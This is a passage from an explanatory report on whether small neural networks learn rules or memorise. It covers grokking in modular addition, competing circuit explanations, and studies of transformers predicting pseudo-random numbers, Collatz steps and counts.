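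The jump in accuracy is therefore a poor guide to when the network learned to add. If Nanda and colleagues had deleted everything but the key frequencies partway through circuit formation, the network would have done much better on held-out sums than it did intact. A researcher relying on the test score at that point would have said the network was only memorising, even though it had already built part of the rule.

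Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay. Both methods fit the training sums, but the completed circuit does so with smaller weights, so weight decay pushes the network towards it. Without weight decay or a similar constraint, their network did not grok in the runs they tried, and its excluded loss did not rise. Power and colleagues' division network did grok without weight decay, though it took far longer than the 40,000 passes that Nanda and colleagues used in their main experiment.

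The amount of training data matters too. With 30–50% of the sums modulo 113, the networks grokked. With 60% or more they generalised straight away, and with 10% or 20% they hadn't generalised after 40,000 passes. Nanda and colleagues suggest that memorising more sums takes larger weights, while the rule takes the same weights however many sums there are, so with enough data the rule needs smaller weights than memorising does. This fits the result modulo 53, where 30% of the table is only about 840 sums and the network needed five times as much weight decay to generalise. It fits less well with the result modulo 401, where networks that trained on 10% of the table had about 16,000 sums to memorise, four times as many as the main network, and still never generalised.

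The account of how training finds the circuit also has a gap. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that the ability of waves to represent modular addition doesn't explain why gradient descent arrives at them. It also objects that He and colleagues describe the weights in terms of waves from the start, and so assume the connection with modular addition that needs explaining. Filling this gap wouldn't change what the finished network does.

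### Why the weights tell us more than the score

A network can get many held-out sums right without learning a rule. He and colleagues also trained a network on 75% of the sums modulo 23 to study grokking. In the memorisation phase, the only held-out sums it got right were training sums with the two numbers swapped, but these make up roughly 70% of the held-out data. It got the training sums right too. The network didn't have to learn that order makes no difference, because it received the two embeddings already added together, so 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 were the same input.

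The network that adds modulo 113 receives its two numbers separately, and only about 30% of its held-out sums are swapped versions of training sums, so this trick can't account for its score. But even though the test covered the whole table, the score doesn't show which method the network used. It could have used different tricks for different parts of the table, which together covered nearly all of it. We can say that it has learned the rule, in the sense used here, only if we know that it doesn't combine tricks in this way.

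Most of the missing evidence comes from the weights. The five cosine waves that account for the scores depend on a and b only through a + b, and the same formula covers both training and held-out sums. A collection of separate tricks would be unlikely to fit a single formula, and even less likely to improve when the researchers replaced its scores with that formula. There is also evidence of learned structure, which accuracy doesn't directly measure. The network has arranged the numbers around circles, and it stops working when the researchers remove what it computes from those circles.

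In another test that goes beyond accuracy, He and colleagues took a ReLU network trained on the whole addition table modulo 23 and replaced ReLU with other functions, without further training. ReLU is half the sum of x and |x|, and by their analysis the x part cancels out across the network, leaving the even part, |x|. With |x|, x² or x⁴, all even functions, accuracy stayed at 100%. With x or x³, which have no even part, it fell to about 4%, the level of guessing among 23 answers. The network had trained on every sum, so its original score was no evidence that it had learned a rule. The substitutions are good evidence, because a table of stored answers would probably not survive such drastic changes to the units, and would be even less likely to survive only those that preserve the algorithm.

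Yip and colleagues point out a gap in the analysis by Nanda and colleagues. The analysis describes the MLP's inputs and outputs, but not how the ReLU units turn one into the other. A researcher can check this step by running the MLP on every pair of numbers, but then the explanation of the step is itself a lookup table, which would become impractical for larger inputs.

Yip and colleagues filled the hole for networks with a slightly different algorithm, in which attention simply averages the points for a and b. The average lies at half of the combined angle, so the MLP has to double it. They showed that the units do this in roughly the way that students estimate the area under a curve, by adding up thin rectangles. Each unit supplies one rectangle, and the exact area is

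∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

where φ runs once round the circle. The right-hand side is the score in the algorithm above, multiplied by a constant. From the positions and widths of the rectangles, Yip and colleagues could calculate a limit on the MLP's error without running it on every pair, and the explanation held up in 150 further networks. That comes closer to proving that a network follows a rule than any test score could, though it covers a sister algorithm and not the network that Nanda and colleagues studied.

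The philosophers Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, argue that this work counts against the view of language models as giant lookup tables, because it shows that transformers can learn "general, rule-like algorithms". Their argument refutes the claim that transformers can only memorise. It doesn't show that any particular language model adds by a rule, since language models differ from these networks in size, training data and how they receive numbers.

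Millière and Buckner also say that the embedding essentially memorises which rotation goes with which number. So the network that adds modulo 113 does contain a table, but the table lists the positions of 113 numbers rather than the roughly 3,800 sums in the training data. To add two numbers, the network looks up their positions and computes the answer from them. People do something similar when they add long numbers on paper, since they know single-digit sums by heart and work out the rest.

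## Does grokking show that understanding has replaced memorisation?

During grokking, a network can develop a circuit that adds while it is still failing on held-out sums, and it can retain memorised answers after it has started to pass. Test scores leave out much of what happens inside the network, though they fit the popular account that it first memorises its training data and later comes to understand the rule. The same delay between fitting the training data and doing well on held-out data also occurs in models as simple as linear regression.

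### Why memorisation gives way

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, describe grokking as a competition between a circuit that memorises the training sums and one that computes the rule. Once the network gets its training sums right, training can still lower the loss by raising the scores of the right answers, which brings their probabilities closer to 1. But higher scores require larger weights, which weight decay penalises. Varma and colleagues call a circuit *efficient* if it produces high scores from small weights. Weight decay favours the more efficient circuit, so grokking happens when the circuit that computes the rule is more efficient but slower to develop.

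Nanda and colleagues had already suggested that memorising requires larger weights as the training set grows, while applying the rule does not. Varma and colleagues turned this into a testable prediction and derived others from it. The memorising circuit and the rule circuit should be equally efficient at some *critical dataset size*, and below that size the network should keep memorising however long it trains.

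Varma and colleagues tested this on one-layer transformers that add modulo 113. They trained some networks on random answers, which follow no rule, to measure memorisation alone. They trained others on large shares of the addition table to measure the rule alone, and checked that over 95% of the size of the scores came from the waves that the rotation algorithm uses. As the training set grew, the memorising networks needed larger weights to produce the same scores and the others did not, though the size needed varied considerably with the random starting weights.

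Varma and colleagues then took networks that had learned the whole table and continued training them on a small part of it. The theory predicted that the networks would go back to memorising if that part was smaller than the critical size, and that the strength of weight decay would not affect this threshold. Both predictions held. Accuracy on the remaining sums fell from near perfect to near zero over a narrow range of training-set sizes, and the results for different strengths of weight decay were almost the same. They call this *ungrokking*. It is a problem for the popular account because the networks saw no new or conflicting sums. If they had come to understand addition, we wouldn't expect more practice on a few correct sums to undo that understanding.

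A fourth, more tentative prediction was that a network trained near the critical size might end up with a mixture of the two circuits and get only some of the held-out sums right. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 sums, or 12–16% of the table, and at least six ended this way, including one that levelled off at 83%. Many others spent millions of passes at middling accuracy before generalising fully. The networks that Nanda and colleagues trained on 20% of the table had not generalised after 40,000 passes, but they probably needed more time.

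Predicting such odd behaviour is better evidence for a theory than explaining a familiar curve afterwards. But the theory relies on weight decay, and Power and colleagues' division network grokked without it. Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete, and suspect that gradient descent itself has a similar but weaker effect.

The theory also doesn't explain why the general circuit develops more slowly. Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do You Grok?*, offer an explanation for a simpler network, with one hidden layer whose units square their totals. Early in training, the weights have barely moved from their random starting values, and the network behaves like a *kernel method*. Its answer to a new question x is a weighted sum over the training questions x₁ to xₙ:

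h(x) = λ₁K(x, x₁) + … + λₙK(x, xₙ)

Here K measures how similar two questions are, and training sets only the λs. K itself is fixed before the method sees any data.

A fixed K is a serious limitation when numbers are arbitrary labels. Renaming the numbers in the training data changes the trained network's answers only by the same renaming, a property called *permutation equivariance*. The addition table is therefore no easier for the network to learn than the same table with its labels shuffled. If K treats all labels alike, 47 is no more similar to 48 than to 3. Training sums that contain 47 count as similar to 47 + 38, but sums such as 47 + 3 and 47 + 90 are little help in answering it.

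Mohamadi and colleagues turn this into a theorem. In their main version of the task, the network receives a, b and c and should output p if a + b = c modulo p and 0 otherwise, so there are p³ possible examples. They prove that, for some constant C, any permutation-equivariant kernel method with fewer than Cp³ training examples has an expected squared error of at least p/2, half the error of always answering 0. They prove a similar result for the usual task, in which the network picks an answer. The share of the data that such a method needs therefore doesn't shrink as p grows. A network that fits its training data while keeping its largest weight small needs only a little more than p² examples, a share that does shrink.

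The theorem doesn't give a value for C, so it doesn't prove that 30% of the table is too little modulo 113. But the experiments are consistent with the account, because the network's effective measure of similarity hardly changed until it had fitted the training data, then changed drastically. On this view, the network memorises first because it can't do better early on.

Whether a network generalises after memorising also depends on the table. In *Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used tables of 97 symbols in which each symbol occurs exactly once in every row and column, as in modular addition. Ten of the tables were addition modulo 97 with the labels shuffled. All 30 networks trained on these memorised and then generalised, with a median held-out accuracy of 100%. Another 24 networks trained on random tables that met the same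 condition on rows and columns but had no other rule to learn. These networks fitted their training data but got less than 0.14% of the held-out entries right, when guessing would get about 1%.

### Memorised answers that stay

A network can learn the rule without losing the answers it memorised. Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To Grok or Not to Grok*, trained small networks on half of a modular addition table after replacing 35% of the training answers with random ones. A network can reproduce the random answers only by memorising them. Without weight decay or a similar constraint, the networks reproduced nearly all of their training answers, including the wrong ones, and also got nearly all of the held-out sums right.

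Power and colleagues had already seen one network learn a rule and memorise exceptions to it, but Doshi and colleagues located the two in different hidden units. They measured how strongly each unit's weights were concentrated on a single frequency, found two distinct groups, and then removed units one by one. When they removed the least concentrated units first, the network lost the memorised wrong answers but still got the held-out sums right. Removing the most concentrated units first made it fail the held-out sums while keeping the wrong answers.

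With enough weight decay, the networks stopped memorising, but only after they had generalised. Accuracy was high on both training and held-out data at first, then dropped suddenly to around 65% on the training data, because the network had begun to give the true answers to sums whose answers the researchers had corrupted. Batch normalisation, a technique that rescales the units' outputs, had a similar effect on the network's answers. It scaled down the outputs of the memorising units without removing those units, so even a network that always answers by the rule may contain memorised material.

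Structure can also appear in a network that gets almost no held-out sums right. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, trained networks with one layer of 256 ReLU units on 30% of the sums modulo 97, and corrupted up to 30% of the training answers. With 30% corrupted, the networks got 0.40% of the held-out sums right. Swaroop then replaced each unit's learned weights with three perfect waves, one for a, one for b and one for the answer. The waves kept only the strongest frequency in the unit's weights and the three *phases* at that frequency (how far each wave is shifted). The rebuilt networks got 95.8% of the held-out sums right, using four numbers per unit, or about 1,000 in total, in place of about 75,000 weights.

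The same procedure worked on networks that were trained on correct answers and had just reached 99% accuracy on their training sums. These networks got none of the held-out sums right, but the rebuilt versions got about 85% right. Swaroop concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm the network already has.

Swaroop may have supplied most of the algorithm by supplying the waves, but this can't fully explain the results, because networks rebuilt from random weights did no better than guessing. For a unit to help with addition, the phase of its answer wave has to equal the sum of its two input phases, and training had produced that relation. Still, the rebuilt networks' accuracy depended partly on Swaroop's substitutions. Across all levels of corruption, the rebuilt early networks scored 67–86%, but only 37–63% when Swaroop kept the strengths of the learned waves and the units' learned offsets.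 The procedure also failed on networks with tanh units, whose phases follow a slightly different relation. In the terms used here, the early networks had learned structure but not the rule, since they did not compute the right answers themselves.

Networks may not have to learn all of the machinery for addition. Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, froze the middle layers of two-layer transformers at their random starting values and trained only the embeddings and output weights. With 1,024 numbers in each embedding, these networks got 100% of held-out sums modulo 199 right, and their embeddings formed circles. With 16 numbers in each embedding, they got 1.3% right, compared with 97.2% for a fully trained network of the same size.

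A wide random layer computes many different combinations of its inputs, and the right embeddings can use the ones that help with addition. Training arranged the numbers so that the random layers would add them, rather than building an addition procedure in the layers themselves. Memorisation is an unlikely explanation, because frozen transformers are poor at it. In a separate test with 262,144 arbitrary associations, a frozen transformer memorised about 5% and a fully trained one about 81%.

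### One algorithm or several?

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues argued that two networks can learn different procedures for addition, even from the same training data. Both procedures start by placing the numbers on circles. The *clock*, the rotation algorithm that Nanda and colleagues described, turns the points for a and b into the point at the sum of their angles. The *pizza* takes the midpoint between the two points instead, as in the networks that Yip and colleagues analysed.

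Midpoints of pairs with the same sum all lie on one line through the centre of the circle, like a cut through a pizza. Their distance from the centre depends on how far apart the two numbers are. Modulo 7, at frequency 1, sums that equal 2 work out like this:

| Sum | Clock | Pizza | Pizza point's distance from centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | (−0.22, 0.97) | (0.62, 0.78) | 1.00 |
| 5 + 4 | (−0.22, 0.97) | (−0.56, −0.70) | 0.90 |
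| 0 + 2 | (−0.22, 0.97) | (0.39, 0.49) | 0.62 |
| 3 + 6 | (−0.22, 0.97) | (−0.14, −0.17) | 0.22 |

The clock puts every pair with the same sum at the same point, so those pairs are all equally easy. In the pizza, 3 + 6 lands near the centre, where the lines for different sums meet, so this frequency contributes little to the answer and the network has to rely on other frequencies. Zhong, Liu and colleagues reported pizzas in transformers whose attention weighs both numbers equally, and clocks in transformers that learn their own attention. They also found both in a single network.

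McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clocks and pizzas are versions of a single, more general method. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. Suppose an answer from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder narrows the answer to 3, 10, 17 and so on, the second narrows it to 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 is in both lists.

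This can't work exactly modulo 113, because 113 is prime and doesn't split into smaller factors. According to McCracken and colleagues, the networks do something similar with approximate groups. At each frequency, a unit responds when the answer is in a group of numbers that lie close together on that frequency's circle. At frequency 14, for example, numbers that differ by 8 are neighbours, so 42, 50 and 58 belong together. Other frequencies group the numbers differently, and only the right answer fits all the groups.

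The theory also predicts how many frequencies a network needs. If a network adds up cosine scores at m randomly chosen frequencies, the right answer beats every rival by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, as long as

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

where n is the modulus. For n = 113, ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, four frequencies are enough, close to the three to five that Nanda and colleagues found in their networks. A modulus ten times as large needs only about two more. McCracken and colleagues found that the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, in both transformers and simpler networks. Networks with a single hidden layer and no learned embeddings are different, since they use every available frequency.

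This unity is abstract. McCracken and colleagues compare it to a standard search procedure that programmers can implement in several ways, so clocks and pizzas could still be different implementations. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, that the clock does not arise in practice. They grouped the MLP's units by frequency in the original clock and pizza networks and examined the values entering them. In the groups they plotted from both networks, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation, and the points filled a disc, as the pizza requires. If a network had computed a clock by that stage, its points would all have been on the disc's edge.

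They also proved that clocks can't occur at that stage if each unit receives one wave in a plus one wave in b, with phases that follow the same distribution for both numbers. The points form the disc if the two phases are identical, and a doughnut-shaped surface, or *torus*, if they are independent. The torus keeps the positions of a and b separate. A simple network that receives the two embeddings side by side produced a torus. The two shapes are closely related, since flattening the torus in the right way gives the disc.

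None of this undermines Nanda and colleagues' finding that the MLP's output contains cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)). The disagreement is over how the network computes them. The case against the clock seems good, though the two papers that argue for unity share most of their authors.

The same method can work for a different operation. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, used Nanda and colleagues' set-up but trained the network to multiply modulo 113, leaving out zero. Earlier researchers had found waves of every frequency in networks that multiply, which suggested a messier algorithm than the one for addition. Nguyen first relabelled the numbers so that multiplication became addition, which Power and colleagues had pointed out is possible modulo any prime. Each number's new label is the power to which 3 must be raised to give that number modulo 113, called its *discrete logarithm*.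 For example, 7 is 3⁸ and 17 is 3⁵, so 7 × 17 is 3⁸⁺⁵, or 3¹³, which is 6.

With the numbers in order of their exponents, the network's embeddings had just four key frequencies, and 496 of the 512 MLP units had a single dominant one. In ordinary numerical order, none of the units did. The network had turned multiplication into addition of exponents and then added by the usual method. At one of its key frequencies, 7, which is 3⁸ modulo 113, lies between 40 (3⁷) and 21 (3⁹). Nguyen found the same mechanism with about 80% of the random starting points tried, so it is common but perhaps not universal. The network had earlier seemed messy, which is a warning that disorderly-looking weights may have a simple structure that a researcher trying to detect memorisation has not thought to look for.

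*Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (Ootani, 2026) studied a transformer with only 11,856 weights and 16 numbers in each embedding, on arithmetic with moduli up to 10. The networks that generalised had regular, periodic outputs, but they had not arranged the digits in the familiar clean circle. The evidence for a shared algorithm is strong for the standard experiments on modular addition, but it doesn't cover every network that learns the task.

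### What the delay is evidence of

A long delay shows that training reached a solution that fits the training data long before it reached one that also works on held-out data. It doesn't show what kind of solution came later. Varma and colleagues illustrate this, perhaps unintentionally, with a simulation they built to test their theory. It contains two lookup tables. Both have the right answers to the training questions, but only one has the right answers to the test questions. Gradient descent adjusts only how strongly each table counts. When the researchers made the better table more efficient but slower to learn, the simulation produced the standard grokking curve, although it contained only lookup tables.

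Memorised tables can also get unseen questions right if someone combines them correctly. Ootani compared one small network trained on a composite calculation with a pair of networks trained on its parts, using the same amount of data. The pair succeeded in all 10 runs and the single network in none. Ootani attributes this to memorisation. A calculation such as ab + cd modulo 10 has 10,000 possible inputs, but each multiplication or addition in it needs a table of only 100 entries.

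A delay between fitting the training data and doing well on held-out data does not require a switch from one mechanism to another. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, produced such a delay in linear regression, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Their model had four weights and two training examples. The weight on the one relevant input started at 0.0005, and the weights on the three misleading inputs each started at 0.9. The model soon classified its training examples correctly, but took around 2,000 passes to do about as well on held-out ones. Without weight decay, it showed no late improvement. The researchers also found delays in Gaussian processes, statistical models that predict from the similarity between data points. In neural networks, the delay grew roughly exponentially with the number of irrelevant random inputs added.

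Levi and colleagues (2023), whose work Miller and colleagues summarise, proved that a linear model learning to imitate another linear model can also have a large gap between training and held-out accuracy. They say the model "groks without understanding". That phrase needs some care, because a linear model that ends up with the right weights has learned the rule, in the sense used here. But it learns the rule as a few weights move towards their correct values, which is not a change from memorising to understanding.

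The length of the delay also depends on details that have little to do with what the network finally learns. Mohamadi and colleagues could shorten or remove it by changing the scale of the starting weights. Model size matters too. In *Model Capacity Determines Grokking through Competing Memorisation and Generalisation Speeds*, Song and Ye measured how quickly networks of different sizes memorise random answers and how quickly they generalise on modular arithmetic. Grokking appeared near the size at which the two speeds cross, not as soon as a network was large enough to memorise its training set. Larger networks memorise faster, so a large network can show a delay on a task that a small one learns without any.

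Chance also plays a large part. Ootani repeated training runs with a different number of processor threads, which changes only the order in which the computer adds numbers, and so the rounding errors. In 49 of 300 cases, this changed whether the run succeeded, defined as reaching 70% held-out accuracy, though the overall success rate did not detectably change. In Gu and colleagues' experiments with shuffled addition tables, the random choices made in training accounted for about 93% of the variation in when the networks generalised, yet nearly all the networks ended up with almost perfect accuracy. The timing of a jump in accuracy is therefore poor evidence of what a network has learned, and a single run is an unreliable test of whether networks of its kind can learn it.

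## Do models trained to continue sequences find the rule behind them?

A network that groks modular addition needs only one rule, because all its correct training sums follow it. A model trained to continue sequences may face a different rule in each sequence, with only the items so far to go on. Take this one:

7, 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, …

Each number is 5 times the previous one plus 3, modulo 16, so the next is 14. Every number from 0 to 15 appears once in each cycle of 16, so knowing how often each number occurs doesn't help to predict the next. A model that relies only on frequencies gives each number a probability of 1/16, for a loss of 2.77, while a model that applies the rule can bring its loss close to 0. Next-token prediction therefore rewards finding the rule, and it also rewards partial progress. The numbers alternate between odd and even, and a model that has learned only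 this pattern can rule out half the candidates and cut its loss to 2.08.

A model can sometimes predict a sequence correctly without learning its rule. This sequence starts again at 7 after 16 steps, so if the model's *context* (the stretch of the sequence it receives) is longer than that, it can copy the number from 16 places earlier without doing any arithmetic. Correct predictions are evidence that a model has learned a rule only where copying and simple statistics would fail.

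### Pseudo-random numbers

Programmers use rules like this one to produce numbers that look random. They call such a rule a *linear congruential generator*, and its formula is

xₜ₊₁ = (a·xₜ + c) mod m

Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, trained transformers on sequences from many generators and tested them on sequences from other generators. In the easier version, the test generators had a new multiplier a and increment c but the same modulus m as in training. In the harder version, m was new too. Every test sequence went through all m possible numbers before repeating.

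Some training sequences did repeat within the context, which was 256 numbers long in one of the harder runs. In that run, the model learned early to copy from those sequences. Much later, it grokked the sequences that were too long to copy, and at the same time began to succeed on a modulus of 2,048, which the researchers had kept out of training. Models trained only on long sequences also generalised, so they did not need to learn copying from short ones first.

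The numbers in the example leave remainders of 3, 2, 1, 0, 3, 2, 1, 0, 3 when divided by 4, so a network can copy the last two binary digits of each number from the one four places earlier. The other digits also become easier to predict, because each number is 4 more than the one four places earlier, modulo 16. The network can copy the last three digits by looking back eight places. With more context, it can look back further and has less left to work out.

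Tao and colleagues found this method in a single-layer transformer with a fixed modulus of 2,048. Its accuracy jumped at positions 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. At each position, its attention was strongest on the number whose distance back was the largest available power of two. When the researchers blocked all but this strongest link, the network still copied the low digits but could no longer predict the high ones, which required weaker links to other positions.

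The network needs far more numbers than a mathematician would to find a and c, and it doesn't work them out the same way. If the modulus is 16, the numbers 7, 6 and 1 are enough to find both. The differences between them are −1 and −5, so a is 5, and c is 6 − 5 × 7 = −29, or 3 modulo 16. With fixed moduli up to 2³² (about 4.3 billion), the context the network needed for 100% accuracy grew roughly as the fourth root of the modulus, so a modulus 16 times as large needed about twice as many numbers. Given enough context, the network computes what the generator computes, but early in a sequence it makes errors that simple algebra would avoid.

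A new modulus is harder because which earlier numbers are useful depends on the modulus's prime factors. Tao and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on moduli up to 2,457, but left out 1,800, 2,048 and 2,352. One of its *attention heads* (separate units of the attention mechanism) concentrated on the largest numbers so far. Every number in the sequence is smaller than the modulus, so the largest gives a rough estimate of it. The researchers replaced this head's output with its output for a sequence whose modulus was 1,024. The model then often predicted numbers below 1,024, and changing other heads had no similar effect.

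Other heads grouped numbers by their remainders after division by various small numbers, such as 14. When the researchers disabled the head that used 14, the model lost the base-7 digits of its predictions for the modulus 2,352, which is 2⁴ × 3 × 7², but still did better than chance on the base-2 and base-3 digits. This is good evidence that the model uses these groupings, though Tao and colleagues could not say exactly how it computes the higher digits. A larger model handled unseen moduli up to 65,536, but the researchers measured how much context it needed to reach 60% accuracy, not 100%.

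### Rules given by example

A model can also learn each rule in its training data without learning how to work out a new one. *Learning to grok* (He, Doshi and colleagues, 2024) tested these abilities separately, using rules of the form z = ax + by modulo 29. There are 841 such rules, one for each choice of a and b. Each sequence contained up to 32 examples of one rule, written as x, y, z, x, y, z and so on, and the model had to predict every z. The researchers held out some of the rules and some of the pairs (x, y).

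They found four kinds of result:

| Result of training | Known rule, new pair | New rule, known pair | New rule, new pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorises examples | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Learns the training rules | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |
| Handles new rules on known pairs only | Fails | Succeeds | Fails |
| Handles new rules in general | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

In the second row, the model has memorised a list of rules rather than a list of answers. According to He and colleagues, it compares the examples with the rules on its list and applies the one that fits. When there are too many training rules to store, it has to work out a new rule from the examples. Six-layer models began to solve problems with new rules when they trained on about 256 rules, and their accuracy on the training rules fell as this ability appeared. With exactly 256, the ability faded if training went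 on too long, so a test at the end would have missed it.

The models had two methods for new rules. The simpler one, *ratio matching*, works only if the new pair is a multiple of an earlier one. Suppose the rule is z = 2x + 3y and the context includes the pair (1, 2), for which z is 8. The pair (3, 6) is three times as large, so its z is 3 × 8 = 24. The more general method, *modular regression*, combines examples. If the context also includes (1, 3), for which z is 11, then z for (2, 5) is 8 + 11 = 19.

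Ratio matching lets a model answer only 29 of the 841 pairs from one example, and about a third of them from ten examples with different ratios. A model that combines examples could in principle answer every pair after seeing two with different ratios. Two-layer models still relied on ratio matching after ten or so examples. Four-layer models started with ratio matching, then switched to combining examples as more became available, and were nearly perfect after that. He and colleagues inferred this from which pairs each model got right, and found further signs of it inside the models. The attention heads arranged the numbers on circles in order of their discrete logarithms, as in Nguyen's network for multiplication.

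A model may fail to learn the rule even when training rewards it for doing so. He et al. chose the training rules in sets of four and gave every rule an equal share of each *batch*, the group of examples used for one weight update. With ordinary random batches, the models failed to learn any of the rules.

### What wrong answers reveal

A network's errors can show how much of a rule it has learned, as in work on the Collatz sequence. In this sequence, an even number n is followed by n/2 and an odd one by (3n + 1)/2. Mathematicians conjecture that the sequence reaches 1 from any positive whole number, but nobody has proved it.

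Charton and Narayanan (2025), in *Transformers know more than they can tell*, trained transformers to jump ahead in the sequence. Given an odd number, the model had to predict the number the sequence reaches after climbing to an even number and then halving until it is odd again. From 7, for example, the sequence climbs through 11 and 17 to 26, then halves to 13, so the right answer is 13. The models trained on separate pairs, such as 7 and 13, rather than on full sequences.

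There were 56 models, one for each way of writing numbers from base 2 to base 57. Each trained on about 300 million pairs with starting numbers up to a trillion, which is less than 0.1% of the possibilities, so storing the answers would have been almost no help in the test. Accuracy ranged from 25% in base 3 to 99.7% in bases 16, 24 and 32. It rose in sudden jumps, and the models stopped at the same levels whatever their base. The levels correspond to particular numbers of upward steps and halvings:

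| Accuracy | New types of input learned at this level | Share of odd numbers covered so far |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1 step up, 1 halving | 25% |
| 37% | 2 up, 1 halving | 37.5% |
| 55–56% | 1 up, 2 halvings; 3 up, 1 halving | 56.3% |
| 71% | 1 up, 3 halvings; 2 up, 2 halvings; 4 up, 1 halving | 71.9% |

Models got more than 95% of inputs right for the types they had learned and less than 1% for the others. The base-27 model could handle one upward step followed by up to three halvings. When the input needed four or more halvings, it nearly always stopped after three. From 53, for instance, the sequence goes 80, 40, 20, 10, 5, so the right answer is 5, but a model that stops after three halvings would answer 10. Charton and Narayanan found that in over 90% of failures, across all the models, the model had calculated correctly but for the wrong number of steps.

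Such errors are more informative than the accuracy. A model that scores 71% has learned part of the task very well, though the score might suggest a vague grasp of the whole. A score of 99.7% can hide a gap in what a model has learned. The base-24 model failed on every test input that needed 11 or more upward steps. Only one odd number in 1,024 needs that many, so these failures barely affect the score. The smallest such number is 2,047, for which the right answer is 88,573.

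Charton and Narayanan say that their models neither rely on shortcuts nor learn a general algorithm. In this report's terms, each model has learned the rule for some types of input, but its method for the task as a whole is an unusually good shortcut built from correct pieces of the rule. Part of the problem may be that long runs of upward steps are rare in training. The researchers made them more common and judged that this brought no overall improvement. Accuracy fell to near zero for the models in odd bases, but rose from 90.3% to 97.3% in base 54 with one of the new mixtures, so the limit probably isn't the same for every model.

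A good score on random inputs may also be a poor guide to how a model handles a particular sequence. *Abstraction, Reasoning and Deep Learning* (2021) uses the "Look and Say" puzzle, which begins 1, 11, 21, 1211, 111221. Each term describes the one before it. The last term shown has three 1s, two 2s and one 1, so the next is 312211.

Suppose a network learned only to write a 1 in front of every digit. It would be right whenever no digit appears twice in a row, which is true of about 66% of random five-digit numbers. In the real sequence, it would fail at the second term, turning 11 into 1111 instead of 21. The terms also grow by about 30% at each step, so even a network that rarely errs has more chances to get a term wrong.

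*Abstraction, Reasoning and Deep Learning* starts from experiments with this sequence and argues more generally that neural networks do badly at tasks that need abstraction. That judgement was based on the networks of 2021 and now looks too sweeping, because the models of Tao and colleagues and of He and colleagues both extracted unfamiliar rules from examples.

### Keeping count

Counting is one of the oldest tests of whether a network has found the rule behind a sequence. In 2001, Gers and Schmidhuber trained LSTMs on strings of n a's followed by n b's, and found that the networks could handle longer strings than those in training. A network can't predict how many a's there will be, but once the b's begin, the rest of the string is fixed. To predict where the string ends, the network must have kept some record of the count.

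Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) used a similar task in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* to find out what that record looks like. The network received between 1 and 20 items, then a signal, and had to produce the same number of response tokens followed by an end marker. No token stood for a number. Grant and colleagues counted a trial as correct only if every response token and the end marker were right, because a network that always predicted another response token would get about 91% of the tokens after the signal right without ever completing a sequence.

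They kept the quantities 4, 9, 14 and 17 out of training and studied networks that scored above 99%. Some were *recurrent* networks, such as LSTMs, which carry information from one token to the next only in a list of numbers called the *hidden state*. Others were two-layer transformers, which can use all the earlier tokens at every step.

Grant and colleagues looked for a count by transplanting part of the hidden state from one run into another. If a network has received three items and the transplanted part carries a count of seven, the network should behave as though it had received seven. In one small LSTM, the activity of two of the 20 units rose and fell closely with the count, but transplanting those two units produced the right behaviour only 39.9% of the time. The researchers then trained a search procedure to find the combination of all 20 units that best carried the count. Transplanting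 that combination worked 82.6% of the time, so the network did hold a count, but it was spread across more than one or two units.

Recurrent networks like this one seem to count up as the items arrive and count down as they respond. But their counts weren't quite like variables in a computer program. In a larger recurrent network that the researchers examined closely, transplants worked less well for larger numbers and when the old and new counts were further apart. During training, task accuracy and the success of the transplants rose together, with no long period in which the networks answered correctly by other means before developing a count.

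The method is weaker when the search has more freedom. In another version of the task, the same token served as both item and response. A flexible search found a count that went up and then down, and transplants of it worked more than 95% of the time. But the search did just as well with a different program, which keeps separate counts of items and responses and stops when they match. Both descriptions can predict and control the network's behaviour, so a successful transplant does not show which one better describes how the network works.

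The transformers solved the task by recomputing the count at each step, in effect adding 1 for every item and subtracting 1 for every response, rather than by keeping a running count. When Grant and colleagues replaced the hidden state at one position with a state from another run, the transformers continued as they would have without the swap in about 96% of trials. Grant and colleagues also proved, under simple assumptions, that a transformer can pass a running total forward by only one position per layer, so two layers are too few to count 20 items this way.

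Some transformers also used a shortcut, inferring the count from the position of the signal, which comes later when there are more items. When the researchers added filler tokens that the network had to ignore, position no longer reliably indicated the count. The adding account then fitted the transformers better, and 93.5% of transplants had the predicted effect, up from 80.0%.

All these networks passed the same test, but some kept a count, others recomputed it, and some relied partly on position. The held-out quantities were between 1 and 20, so success on them doesn't show that the networks could count to 30.

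### Probing a model for the meaning of programs

Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, make the most direct claim about semantics. They studied programs that steer a robot around an eight-by-eight grid with five commands: move, turn left, turn right, pick up a marker and put down a marker. Following the theory of programming languages, they define a program's meaning as the series of states it produces from each starting point. This is meaning in the structural sense, since the grids are themselves strings of tokens.

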